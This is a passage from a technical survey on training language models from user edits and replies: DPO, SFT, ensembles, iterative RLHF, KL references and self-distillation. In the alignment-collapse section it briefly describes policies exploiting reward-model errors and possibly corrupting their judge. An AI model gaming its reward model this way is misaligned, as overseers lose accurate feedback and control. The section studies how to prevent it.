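In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found problems with the test itself. They gave assistants different subsets of the true preferences and checked whether those with better information needed fewer edits. The correlation between PRELUDE's measure of preference accuracy and edit distance was only −0.43. One reason is that edit distance varied a lot even between drafts written from identical instructions. Some of the hidden preferences also overlap ("short", "brief" and "concise" appear in four of the five sets for summaries), and others, such as "clear", describe what a language model does anyway. The simulated user's check is also yes-or-no, so a draft that meets most of the preferences can pass and get the same score as a perfect one.

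Their replacement, PLUME, drops editing altogether. The simulated user and the assistant each write their own version, so the assistant's draft can't influence the user's, and a judge model scores how well the assistant's text meets each preference, from −2 to 2. Averaged over four language models, the scores were:

| Method | Score on PLUME |
|---|---|
| No preference in the prompt | −1.00 |
| CIPHER, one retrieved preference | 0.14 |
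| CIPHER's approach with reworded prompts | 0.74 |
| PROSE | 1.07 |
| The user's past texts as examples | 1.37 |
| PROSE plus examples | 1.49 |
| Oracle | 1.83 |

PROSE, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues' own method, rewrites the inferred preference several times, producing a new draft each time to check whether it is closer to the user's text. It then drops any part of the preference that the user's other texts don't support. About two thirds of PROSE's lead over CIPHER comes from better prompts, which the third row already has. Plain examples did far better than CIPHER, the reverse of the result on PRELUDE. But CIPHER had to learn from finished texts here, which it wasn't designed for, so PLUME doesn't settle which method learns more from edits.

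In a small test, 16 people preferred PROSE plus examples to examples alone 69% of the time, and to CIPHER 92% of the time.

### Strong and weak editors

Misra and colleagues ran the comparison that bears most directly on the theory. They adapted PRELUDE, keeping its research abstracts and scientific articles but replacing its other sources with books and US bills, and this time they fine-tuned the assistant, Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen 3 32B simulated the user, editing 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails to make a log for training.

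They made each log twice, once with a strong simulated editor and once with a weak one. The strong editor revises the draft to meet every preference for that source. The weak editor picks some of the preferences at random and ignores the rest, so it might fix the tone of one email and the length of the next. Neither editor would change a draft that already meets all the preferences, so the ideal assistant is the same for both. The editors differ in how far one edit moves a draft toward meeting all the preferences.

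After training, each model wrote 200 new drafts for a strong editor, regardless of which editor had produced its training log. Misra and colleagues ran this with three random seeds and divided each edit distance by the length of the draft.

### Two ways to combine the methods

Besides SFT and DPO, Misra and colleagues tested two combinations. One, the early ensemble, is a single model whose loss for each edit is the DPO loss plus λ times the SFT loss. They tried values of λ from 0.5 to 1. The SFT loss lets the model learn from drafts that the user left unchanged. It also helps keep the edited text from becoming less likely, which can happen with DPO alone.

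The late ensemble keeps the SFT model, the DPO model and the early ensemble as separate models, and learns which one to use from the edits that users make after deployment. This is a bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing between slot machines (one-armed bandits) with unknown payouts. The late ensemble tries each model once. After that, in round t, it uses the model with the lowest value of

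average cost so far − α √(log t / N),

where N is the number of times it has used that model. The second term favours models it has rarely tried, since their averages are less reliable. Misra and colleagues set α to 150, roughly the number of edits that the untrained model's drafts needed, and didn't tune it.

Suppose that 60 rounds have gone like this:

| Model | Times used | Average edits | Subtract | Result |
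|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8 | 90 | 107.5 | −17.5 |
| DPO | 12 | 160 | 87.8 | 72.2 |
| Early ensemble | 40 | 40 | 48.1 | −8.1 |

The early ensemble has the best average, but the SFT model writes the next draft because it has been tried only eight times. If that draft also needs about 90 edits, the SFT model is tried once more before the late ensemble returns to the early ensemble. Because it keeps testing other models, the late ensemble will do worse than simply using the best model when one model is always best.

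### What the comparison found

The table gives the average cost per round and its variation across seeds. "Strong" and "weak" refer to the editor who produced the training log.

| | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.946 ± 0.01 | 0.945 ± 0.02 | 0.511 ± 0.03 | 0.492 ± 0.01 |
| SFT | 0.538 ± 0.02 | 0.930 ± 0.19 | 0.416 ± 0.05 | 0.454 ± 0.03 |
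| DPO | 1.079 ± 0.06 | 0.827 ± 0.06 | 0.337 ± 0.00 | 0.337 ± 0.01 |
| Early ensemble | 0.209 ± 0.09 | 0.359 ± 0.01 | 0.344 ± 0.06 | 0.486 ± 0.01 |
| Late ensemble | 0.277 ± 0.13 | 0.440 ± 0.03 | 0.420 ± 0.11 | 0.374 ± 0.04 |

On summaries, the early ensemble was far better than either method it combines. With a strong editor's log, its drafts needed less than half as many edits per word as SFT's and about a fifth as many as DPO's. On emails, DPO's drafts needed the fewest edits on average, though with a strong editor's log it barely beat the early ensemble. With a weak editor's log, the early ensemble was hardly better than no training. Misra and colleagues suggest they may have chosen a poor λ, because they picked it by how well the model predicted 200 held-out edits, and a model that predicts edits well may still write drafts that need many.

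The early ensemble had learned the styles but also sometimes used them in the wrong context. It wrote questions and answers for one text where the user wanted emojis and foreshadowing, and ordinary prose for another where the user wanted questions and answers.

### Which results fit the theory

SFT's results fit the theory best. In theory, its error floor should be higher when users are less likely to write the best response. On summaries, its cost rose from 0.538 with a strong editor's log to 0.930 with a weak editor's, though the second figure varied a lot between seeds. On emails, the rise was small enough to be noise.

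The bound for DPO doesn't depend on how thoroughly people edit. Consistent with this, DPO did equally well on emails with both logs. With the weak editor's log, DPO also had a lower average than SFT on both tasks, but only the difference on emails was larger than the noise.

DPO's results on summaries are harder to explain. It did worse with the thorough edits than with the partial ones, and worse than the untrained model. Poor coverage might be the reason, because a strong editor turns a plain summary into something Llama would rarely have written, and DPO can go wrong on responses unlike those in the log. Misra and colleagues didn't measure coverage, so this is a guess.

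This is a loose test of the theory. Even a strong editor will almost never write the single best response word for word when the response is a long summary, so γ in the SFT bound is close to zero for both editors. The simulated users also edit only toward their preferences, but the balance equation requires edits in both directions. None of the bounds covers the early ensemble, which did best on summaries.

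### Is the late ensemble the safest choice?

Misra and colleagues recommend the late ensemble because it has the smallest worst-case gap, which is the furthest a method falls behind the best one in any of the four settings. The gap is 0.577 for SFT, 0.870 for DPO, 0.1612 for the early ensemble and 0.1586 for the late ensemble. The two ensembles are effectively tied, since the late ensemble's gap varied by 0.04 between seeds. The early ensemble had a lower cost than the late ensemble in three of the four settings, and a slightly lower average cost over all four (0.350 against 0.378).

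The late ensemble looks better if we calculate the gaps from the averages in the table. Its largest gap is then 0.084, compared with 0.150 for the early ensemble. The published figures are probably higher because Misra and colleagues found the worst gap for each seed and then averaged those gaps, which penalizes a method whose results vary a lot between seeds.

On emails with a strong editor's log, the late ensemble scored 0.420, slightly worse than all three of the models it was choosing from. It only passes on their drafts, so in a long enough test its score has to fall between the best and the worst of theirs, and this result reflects chance variation. Three runs of 200 rounds are too few to separate the two ensembles.

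The main reason to choose the late ensemble is its result on emails with a weak editor's log, where the early ensemble failed and the late ensemble could fall back on the DPO model. A developer who doesn't know in advance which method will fail may accept some extra edits in other settings in return for that fallback, but also has to train and keep three models.

### A different model as the user

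People who use an assistant after training may not be the ones who produced the log. To simulate this, Misra and colleagues tested the same trained models with Llama 3.3 70B as the user.

| | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.850 | 0.856 | 0.424 | 0.424 | 0.665 |
| SFT | 0.489 | 0.770 | 0.338 | 0.387 | 0.512 |
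| DPO | 0.965 | 0.780 | 0.296 | 0.305 | 0.781 |
| Early ensemble | 0.185 | 0.258 | 0.241 | 0.400 | 0.096 |
| Late ensemble | 0.251 | 0.340 | 0.312 | 0.343 | 0.086 |

Every cost was lower than before, even for the untrained model, so Llama seems to have edited less than Qwen. The ensembles stayed well ahead on summaries, and the early ensemble now also did best on emails with a strong editor's log. The late ensemble again had the smallest worst-case gap, but the margin was within the variation between seeds. DPO lost its advantage over SFT on summaries with a weak editor's log, which had been one of the results that fitted the theory.

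The new user had the same hidden preferences as the old one, so the test shows that the trained models can cope with a different editing style, but not whether they can cope with different preferences.

### What the experiments left out

Both DPO and the early ensemble tended to repeat themselves until they reached the limit of 1,000 tokens, whatever settings Misra and colleagues tried. For every method, they therefore cut off any output once it had repeated 200 characters in a row. The scores were measured with this cutoff, and without it the repetitive models would presumably have needed more editing. Long drafts alone can't explain DPO's score of 1.079 on summaries, because the edit distance can exceed the length of the draft only if the edited version is longer.

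The experiments also left out the cost learner, even in a simpler form without its pessimistic cost. The cost learner is the only one of the three basic methods that penalises reverse KL on the model's own outputs, so the experiments don't show whether that penalty would have prevented the repetition, or whether learning from edit distance works at all in this setting.

CIPHER is also missing from the comparison. Its earlier results can't be used here because they involved different models and units, and partly different texts. Its task was also different, since it started with no history and learned during the 200 rounds, while the fine-tuned models had already trained on 10,000 or 20,000 edits, a number few individual users would ever reach.

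The largest omission in these experiments is human users. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a simplified version of PRELUDE with GPT-4o as the user and then with 30 human participants. Each user edited summaries for one audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. One assistant saw the user's last five edits as examples, another kept a running list of inferred preferences, and a third did not learn from the edits.

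When GPT-4o played the user, both learning methods beat the third assistant after a single edit, then stopped improving. With human users, the examples led to no significant improvement over ten summaries. The running list did lead to one, but only eight people used that version, and they seem mostly to have deleted sentences without rewriting anything. Gröner and Chiou concluded that neither method had helped.

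They think GPT-4o's style was easy to learn because it was more extreme and more consistent than a person's. Its summaries for children averaged 157 tokens after editing, while people's averaged 88. GPT-4o also doesn't get tired, whereas many people settled for quickly shortening the text.

Their study also has weaknesses. Of the 76 people they recruited, 12 didn't finish. They excluded 18 more for working too fast and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, although real users often leave drafts alone. They report that looser exclusion rules didn't change their conclusions. They also left out the retrieval step that CIPHER relies on and didn't fine-tune anything, so their results don't directly contradict either of the earlier papers. But the results show that a method can succeed with a simulated user and fail with people doing the same task.

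Before editing, the participants also rated how suitable each summary was for its audience. The correlation between these ratings and how much each summary was then edited was only −0.32, so a method that reliably lowers edit distance may not produce drafts that people think are much better.

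## What does reverse KL do when training is repeated on fresh feedback?

The fine-tuned models in those simulations learned from one log of edits and then stayed fixed. In products, developers often repeatedly deploy a model, collect feedback on what it writes, and update it. Anthropic and Meta both ran RLHF on a roughly weekly cycle like this for early versions of Claude and Llama.

When training is repeated, the reverse-KL penalty also affects what later rounds can learn from, because it constrains the model that writes the drafts people see. The developer also has to choose whether the penalty keeps the new model close to the original model or to the latest one. Most of the theory is about annotators' comparisons, and only some of it applies to edits.

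### A bandit problem with a penalty

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2024) models RLHF as a contextual bandit. This resembles the slot-machine problem behind the late ensemble, except that the learner sees a context before choosing, and the options are all the responses it could write. In each round, the learner sees one context, chooses a pair of responses and receives one piece of feedback on which is better. The feedback follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the choice does not affect the next context.

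In earlier theory, the learner's goal was to find the response with the highest reward. Xiong and colleagues instead adopted the reverse-KL objective that developers use in practice, so the target is π*. They studied three settings.

In the offline setting, the learner has a fixed set of comparisons. It should be pessimistic, for the reason that applied to the cost learner: nothing will correct a lucky estimate for a rare response. The new result is a way to build pessimism into DPO. If Γ(y) is the uncertainty about a response's reward, the loss for a winner y′ and a loser y becomes

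−log σ(β log [π(y′)/π_ref(y′)] − β log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] + Γ(y′) − Γ(y)).

When the winner is more uncertain than the loser, the extra term is positive and training raises the winner's probability less. In the earlier example with 1,000 logged drafts, the uncertainty was 0.44 for the brief email and 0.18 for the stiff one. Ordinary DPO would separate them until the first two terms differed by 0.7, their true difference in cost. The pessimistic version subtracts the 0.26 difference in uncertainty and stops at 0.44. Γ has no exact formula for neural networks, but one approximation is to train five reward models and lower a response's score when they disagree about it.

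In the online setting, people label new responses as training proceeds, so trying a rare response produces feedback that can correct a mistake about it. The learner should therefore favor responses whose rewards are uncertain. Xiong and colleagues use two policies. The main policy is the best one according to all the comparisons so far. The second, called the enhancer, writes the other response in each pair to make the comparison informative. It moves toward responses whose rewards are most uncertain relative to the main policy's, but only as far as the expected information justifies the KL distance.

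If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, this scheme needs on the order of d²/ε² comparisons to get within ε of the optimum, and it doesn't require old data that covers the best responses.

The hybrid setting starts with an old dataset and adds new comparisons. Meta did this for Llama 2, adding about 1.4 million comparisons to 1.5 million open-source ones. If the old data is diverse enough, the original model can serve as the enhancer.

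### Iterative DPO

The practical version is iterative DPO. In each round, the developer generates pairs of responses, has them labelled, and runs DPO on all the comparisons collected so far. The reference is the original model in every round.

Computing the ideal enhancer is too hard, so developers approximate it. Anthropic paired models saved at different points in training, and Meta also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. Developers can also generate n responses and keep the one a reward model scores highest. The enhancer's KL divergence from the main policy is then at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.2 when n is 8.

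Xiong and colleagues tested iterative DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. Offline DPO used 77,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses, while iterative DPO used 25,000 of those and 52,000 new ones over three rounds.

They also tested Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO), which gets no new labels from the simulated humans. RSO fits a reward model to the old comparisons, generates responses, and keeps a selection that approximates π* for that reward model. It then uses the reward model to label pairs of the selected responses and runs DPO on them. The selection step can discard nearly all the responses. With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 1 between an average response and the best one, RSO keeps only about one response in 22,000. A multi-step version lowers β gradually and, in the same example, keeps about 40% of responses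 at each of 11 steps.

| Method | New labels | Score, similar prompts | Score, different prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred responses | no | 0.27 | −0.21 |
| Offline DPO | no | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| RSO | no | 2.25 | 1.89 |
| Multi-step RSO | no | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Iterative DPO | yes | 2.67 | 2.46 |

Iterative DPO scored best, but the reward model that produced these scores had also supplied the labels. In a more independent check, GPT-4 compared iterative DPO with offline DPO on 100 prompts. Iterative DPO won 42, lost 13 and tied 45.

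Multi-step RSO came close without new human labels. Much of the gain over offline DPO therefore seems to come from training on newly generated responses, and less from having people label them. Xiong and colleagues suspect that a reward model generalises better than a policy trained on the same comparisons, because rewards are simpler to learn. They still consider fresh human labels better than a learned reward.

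### Why the penalty speeds up learning

Without a penalty, the best policy always writes the highest-reward response, and if two responses tie for best, many policies are equally good. A tiny error in the rewards that swaps the top two responses moves all the probability from one to the other. The reverse-KL penalty makes the best policy unique and stochastic, so a small reward error shifts its probabilities only slightly. Near π*, the excess grows with the square of the error, as it did for the cost learner.

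The bounds in the 2024 bandit paper don't use this fact, which is why they contain 1/ε². Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, do use it. They prove that, in the worst case, any learner needs a number of samples on the order of the smaller of

log N / (βε) and log N / ε²,

where N counts the candidate reward functions. The first is smaller when ε is below β. So the penalty makes learning faster only for a developer who wants an excess smaller than β itself. At β = 0.001, that is a demanding target.

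They also give a method that reaches the fast rate with a single update in the middle:

1. Collect m ratings of the original model's responses, fit a reward model, and compute the best policy for it.
2. Collect n ratings of that policy's responses, refit the reward model on both sets, and compute the final policy.

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the first batch needs D²/β² ratings and the second needs 1/(βε), where ε is the target excess. D² is large if two reward functions can nearly agree on the original model's typical responses but disagree badly on some other response. If D² = 100 and β = 0.2, the first batch needs 2,500 ratings regardless of the target, while the second needs 500 for an excess of 0.01 and 5,000 for 0.001. In earlier bounds, poor coverage multiplied the whole requirement, whereas here it increases only the first batch.

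The first batch of feedback only needs to reduce the reward error below β. Because the best policy depends on reward divided by β, an error that small changes its probabilities by no more than a constant factor. The intermediate policy is therefore close enough to π* that its responses cover those π* would generate.

The same method works with comparisons instead of ratings, but both batches grow by a factor of about e^B, where B is the range of the rewards. This is because, as with DPO, a comparison provides little information when one response is almost certain to win.

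### Learning without an exploration bonus

Neither step of that method seeks out uncertain responses. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) goes further, showing that a learner can act on its current best guess in every round. Each comparison pairs a response from the current policy with one from the original model. The learner then refits its reward model and switches to the best policy for the new estimate, with no bonus or penalty for uncertainty.

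With the reverse KL penalty, regret (the total excess over all T rounds) grows in proportion to log T. Without the penalty, the best possible guarantee grows as √T. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies √T by ten but increases log T by only 50%.

A greedy learner usually fails in bandit problems because a few bad early results can make it abandon the best option permanently. The reverse-KL penalty prevents this by ensuring that any response the original model can produce remains possible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every candidate for the best policy keeps each response's probability within a factor of e^(1/β) of its probability under the original model.

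However, the regret bound contains the same factor, e^(1/β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and 148 when β is 0.2. When β is 0.001, the factor has 435 digits, so the guarantee is useless. The simulations used β = 1 and six possible responses, which are about the most favourable conditions for this setting. Even then, the greedy learner's regret was slightly higher than that of learners with a bonus, though it grew at a similar rate.

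The original model also does some of the exploring, because it writes half of the responses. An assistant that shows only its own draft explores only through its own randomness. Suppose an unlucky estimate puts the cost of the brief email at 1.0 when its true cost is 0.1, and the other two estimates are right. With β = 0.2, the assistant still writes the brief email in 1.3% of drafts, so a thousand drafts would give it about 13 chances to discover the mistake, but with β = 0.02 it does so only about three times in a hundred trillion drafts.

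Other penalties also have this benefit. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, prove that greedy learning has regret of about (log T)² under any strongly convex penalty, meaning roughly one whose curvature never falls below some positive amount. Their preference model allows cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but they assume that the available responses differ in enough ways to reveal every part of the model. Reverse KL still has the practical advantage of a simple formula for the best policy.

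### The original model or the latest one?

All these results measure the penalty from the original model. Some developers measure it from the previous round's model instead, which seems cautious, because no single update can go far. But the updates accumulate. If the predicted costs stay the same, round one gives π_ref exp(−c/β), rescaled. Round two multiplies that by exp(−c/β) again, and after k rounds the policy is proportional to

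π_ref exp(−kc/β).

When each round penalizes divergence from the previous round's model, the policy after k rounds is the optimum for a single round with a penalty of weight β/k on divergence from the original model. Five rounds with β = 1 end at the same policy as one round with β = 0.2, and fifty rounds end with nearly all the probability on the brief email. The effective penalty approaches zero as the rounds continue, which is why Xiong and colleagues kept the original model as the reference.

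*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that penalizing distance from the original model can also keep training from reaching better policies. The usual reinforcement learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), already limits how far each update moves from the current model. It does this by clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio. Developers then add the penalty for moving away from the original model. As training moves the current model away from the original, fewer policies are close to both, and better ones may not be among them.

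Their remedy puts both models into one penalty. With π_t for the current model and a weight α between 0 and 1, the new model minimises

E[c(x, y)] + β [α KL(π || π_ref) + (1 − α) KL(π || π_t)].

Both divergences are averages over π, so we can add their logarithms:

α log (π/π_ref) + (1 − α) log (π/π_t) = log [π / (π_ref^α π_t^(1−α))].

The two penalties are therefore equivalent to one penalty from a weighted geometric mean of the two models. From there, the derivation for a single reference model goes through unchanged, and the optimum is

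π*(y) = π_ref(y)^α π_t(y)^(1−α) exp(−c(y)/β) / Z.

We can also work out where repeated rounds end if the costs stay fixed. Suppose the current model is proportional to π_ref exp(−kc/β). The next one has the same form, with k replaced by (1 − α)k + 1. Starting from k = 0, this climbs toward 1/α and stays there, so the policy settles at π_ref exp(−c/(αβ)), rescaled. With β = 0.4, the probability of the brief email changes like this:

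| Round | Original model only (α = 1) | Both equally (α = 0.5) | Previous round only (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 1.00 |

When costs are fixed, the double penalty ends at the same model as a single penalty of αβ on divergence from the original model, but gets there in smaller steps. Part of its benefit may come from a weaker long-run pull toward the original.

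He and colleagues use a weighted form of SFT called Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR). The current model, π_t, writes several responses to a prompt. Each response gets a weight of (π_ref/π_t)^α exp(A/β), where A is how far its reward exceeds the average for that prompt. The model then trains to imitate the responses in proportion to their weights. The first factor reduces the weight of responses that the original model, π_ref, was unlikely to write. A cap on the weights keeps a few responses from dominating.

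They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three tasks, using feedback from a larger language model. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained model's responses with those of the untrained model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in the table below, is a variant of PPO that needs no separate network to estimate expected reward.

| Win rate over the untrained model | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Mean |
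|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.87% | 80.61% | 82.94% | 78.80% |
| Online DPO | 78.47% | 88.86% | 83.55% | 83.63% |
| GRPO | 83.03% | 86.93% | 85.50% | 85.15% |
| DAR | 98.27% | 93.16% | 85.84% | 92.42% |

Most of DAR's lead over GRPO comes from summaries, and the gap on harmlessness is within the noise. With a newer base model and GPT-5.1 as the judge, DAR again had the best mean, 82.60% against 76.65% for the runner-up. In a test closer to ordinary RLHF, with a reward model trained on human preferences, DAR scored only slightly higher than GRPO on a standard chat benchmark, 8.54 out of 10 against 8.43.

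DAR differs from the methods it was compared with in more than the penalty, so comparing PPO with and without the second model in the penalty better isolates the penalty's effect. On helpfulness, PPO with the double penalty beat the untrained model 88.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for ordinary PPO. When He and colleagues dropped the original model from DAR's penalty (α = 0), the responses became needlessly long and 8% of them never ended.

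They also report that DAR gets more reward than competing methods at a given KL. But they measured DAR's KL partly from the current model, which is normally much closer than the original model, so the comparison doesn't show that DAR gets more reward at the same distance from the original model.

### When the model shapes the data its reward model learns from

Developers retrain the reward model on fresh responses so it can learn about the errors the policy has begun to exploit. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that this can backfire. They treat each cycle as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model then adapts to its responses. Standard training treats the reward model as fixed, so it leaves out the part of the gradient that reflects the policy's effect on the reward model.

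With the missing part restored, the policy should maximise

r(y) + ⟨g, I(y)⟩

minus the usual KL penalty. I(y) is the direction in which the reward model's parameters would move if it trained slightly more on y, and g describes how moving those parameters changes the average score of the policy's responses. The second term therefore measures what writing y now does to future scores. Changing the reference model doesn't bring this term back.

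A cost predictor may wrongly score some odd emails as needing no edits. Ordinary training then makes the model write them as often as possible until the next update. A model that took the next update into account would have less to gain from writing them, because users' edits would soon raise their predicted cost.

Gauthier and colleagues found in small simulations that retraining often fails to fix the reward model when it is too simple to represent what people want. Such a model can't fit every kind of response at once, and the policy's responses keep determining which data it is trained on. They call the resulting failure alignment collapse. Giving the reward model more capacity often improved the standard loop substantially, with no change to the policy's objective.

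Looking ahead isn't automatically a good thing, however. The exact term also favours responses that would lead the retrained reward model to overrate them, so a policy could gain by corrupting its judge. The practical correction, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), is simpler. It looks only at how training on a response would change the score of that same response, which gives a term proportional to

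−[r(y) − U(y)],

where U(y) is the response's true value. Responses that the reward model overrates lose points, and underrated ones gain them. Since nobody knows U, a second version uses the change in the response's score between the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered a score from 0.9 to 0.7, FPO assumes that the response is still overrated and subtracts more.

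In a simulation with a known optimum, ordinary training approached it and then drifted away, while FPO converged to it. Gauthier and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter model for 500 rounds, using another language model to simulate human preferences. They compared the results on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The version of FPO that needs the true values won 440 comparisons against ordinary training and lost 256, a win rate of 63.2% excluding ties. Unlike ordinary training, it used the simulated preferences whenever it chose a response to train on, so better information may explain some of its lead.

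The version a developer could use won 242 comparisons, lost 201, and tied 374. Its win rate excluding ties was 54.6%, which is a small effect. The reward model in this test was also mostly frozen, with only its final layer trained, and such a limited model makes collapse likely.

### What changes when the user writes the second text

The objective and its optimum are the same for edits. The two-batch method also applies fairly directly to the cost learner, because edit distance is a numerical rating of a single draft. A developer could fit a cost model to the original log, deploy an updated assistant, collect a second batch of edits, and refit on both. As before, the cost learner doesn't need the balance equation, but it now requires users to edit the same way from one batch to the next.

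The results about comparisons apply less well to edits, because the learner chooses only one of the two responses. The user writes the other in place of the enhancer, but does so to finish an email, not to make the comparison informative. However, the user can add details, such as "at noon", that an enhancer kept close to the main policy would never produce.

Iterative DPO needs a further change. An annotator's choice between two emails doesn't depend on which model wrote them, so the original model can remain the reference in every round. With edits, the model that wrote the drafts affects how often each pair appears in each order. If we repeat the derivation from the balance equation of Misra and colleagues with drafts from π_t, we get

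P(y′ preferred to y) = σ(log [π*(y′)/π_t(y′)] − log [π*(y)/π_t(y)]).

The reference in the DPO loss should therefore be the model that wrote the drafts.

The four-response example shows what goes wrong if the reference is not updated. After a perfect first round, the model writes the responses with probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, which is π*. The user now turns the first response into the fourth with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, and the fourth into the first with the same probability, so each wins half of these pairs. If the DPO loss still uses the original, uniform model as its reference, it is lowest when the two responses are equally likely, so a second round on these edits alone would undo the first round. If the reference is the latest model, the loss on these edits is lowest when the model stays as it is.

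For this user, taking the latest model as the reference doesn't lead to a model that gives only one answer, although it did when the penalty was combined with fixed costs. The user's editing determines the stopping point. A developer who pools edits from several versions of an assistant needs to record which version wrote each draft and use it as the reference for that edit.

The argument about alignment collapse applies to a cost predictor that a developer keeps retraining on edits, because the assistant's drafts determine which edit costs the predictor is trained on. But FPO's practical version relies on feedback making scores more accurate. If users send a faulty draft without editing it, the log records an edit cost of zero and retraining raises the draft's score. FPO would treat the draft as underrated and encourage more drafts like it.

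## Can a user's written reply take the place of an edit?

People who use a chat system rarely rewrite its answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for the email to Priya and gets the stiff version is more likely to reply "Too formal, and say it's at noon" than to send back a corrected email. The log then contains (x, y, o), with the user's next message o in place of the edited text y′.

Users often reply to a model's answer with feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 34 conversations from WildChat, a public log of people using GPT models for everyday tasks. In 30 of them, the user's second message contained feedback on the first answer. Users rarely gave praise and mostly rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake (with or without a correction) or asked for something missing.

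A reply often gives the reason for a complaint, which an edit leaves out. But it doesn't provide the text that SFT imitates, the second text that DPO needs for a comparison, or the edit distance that the cost learner uses. Developers can convert the reply into one of these, but this loses information. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) ranks training methods by how much they compress verbal feedback. Preference learning compresses it the most because it reduces a judgement to a single number.

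### Scoring the same answer twice

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method that learns from the text of feedback. SDPO was built for problems where the feedback is an error message or a correct solution from another attempt. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) then applied it to users' replies.

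A language model can often fix an answer once someone has told it what was wrong, and the method relies on this ability. The same model should therefore do better at the original task when the user's reply o is added to its prompt x. Kleine Buening and colleagues call this prompted version the hindsight policy, π(· | x, o). They present the reply as a future user message and tell the model to use it as a guide.

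The hindsight policy doesn't write anything. The developer runs the original answer through the model a second time, with the reply in the prompt, and compares the two probabilities of each token:

A_i = log [π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i)],

where y_<i is the part of the answer before token i. Training makes a token more likely when A_i is positive and less likely when it is negative.

In one of their examples, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to the question of whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet." The user replies, "I said YES or NO only." The word "YES" is about as likely with the reply as without it, so its log-ratio is near zero. The mistake comes next, when the model carries on. With made-up probabilities, the comparison at that point might be:

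| After "YES" | Without the reply | With the reply | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.70 | 0.05 | −2.64 |
| End of answer | 0.30 | 0.95 | +1.15 |

The update makes the comma less likely and stopping more likely. The user never wrote the correct answer, and the developer never needed one.

When the user's next message is unrelated to the answer, the log-ratios are close to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with a user who asks for a friendly email to a teammate and then asks for 27 × 4.

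### Reverse KL as the training loss

SDPO minimises

L = Σ_i KL(π(· | x, y_<i) || π̄(· | x, o, y_<i)),

where the bar marks a copy of the model that stays frozen during the update. Without the freeze, training could also reduce the loss by making the hindsight policy ignore the reply. In the table, the KL divergence after "YES" is 1.50.

The gradient of this reverse KL turns out to be the basic update of reinforcement learning, the policy gradient:

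1. At one position, write p for the model's probabilities and q for the frozen ones. The loss is Σ p log(p/q).
2. Its derivative has two parts, Σ ∇p log(p/q) and Σ p ∇log p. The second equals Σ ∇p.
3. Probabilities always sum to one, so Σ ∇p is zero.
4. Since ∇p = p ∇log p, the remaining part is the average under p of log(p/q) ∇log p.
5. Training moves against the gradient, so each update follows the average of A ∇log p, where A = log(q/p) is the log-ratio from before.

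A policy gradient raises the log-probability of each action in proportion to its advantage, a measure of how much better than usual the action was. Here the advantage is the log-ratio. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whereas SDPO gives each token its own. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that using only the token the model wrote, instead of averaging over the whole vocabulary, gives the same update on average. They used this simpler version in their experiments. Both versions treat the preceding words as fixed, so neither penalizes a token for mistakes it leads to later.

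In ordinary RLHF, the reverse KL term only keeps the model close to the reference model. SDPO has no cost function and no β, and improves the model by minimizing reverse KL to a better target. The full RLHF objective also amounts to minimizing reverse KL to a better target, π*, but RLHF has to construct that target from a cost function, while SDPO gets its target by changing the prompt.

However, nothing in the SDPO loss keeps the model near its starting point. The hindsight policy changes with the model, so the effect of a logged complaint can grow if it pushes the model the same way at every update. The same thing happened when each round's penalty was measured from the previous round's model. Hübotter and colleagues found that training was more stable when the frozen copy was a slow-moving average of recent models or was mixed with the original model. Training was also more stable when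 they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two distributions symmetrically.

Reverse KL is also slow to teach a model words it would hardly ever write. Suppose the probability of "at" after "Thursday" is 0.001 without the reply and 0.6 with it. By the one-step formulas of Tajwar and colleagues, a forward-KL step raises the score of "at" by 0.6 times the learning rate, while a reverse-KL step raises it by only 0.007 times the learning rate. If the developer uses only sampled tokens, training directly raises the score of "at" only when the model writes it, about once in a thousand drafts. SFT on an edited email would include "at noon" in the training text. A reply is therefore a better substitute for an edit when the user wants something removed than when the user wants something new.

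### Does SDPO maximise what the user wants?

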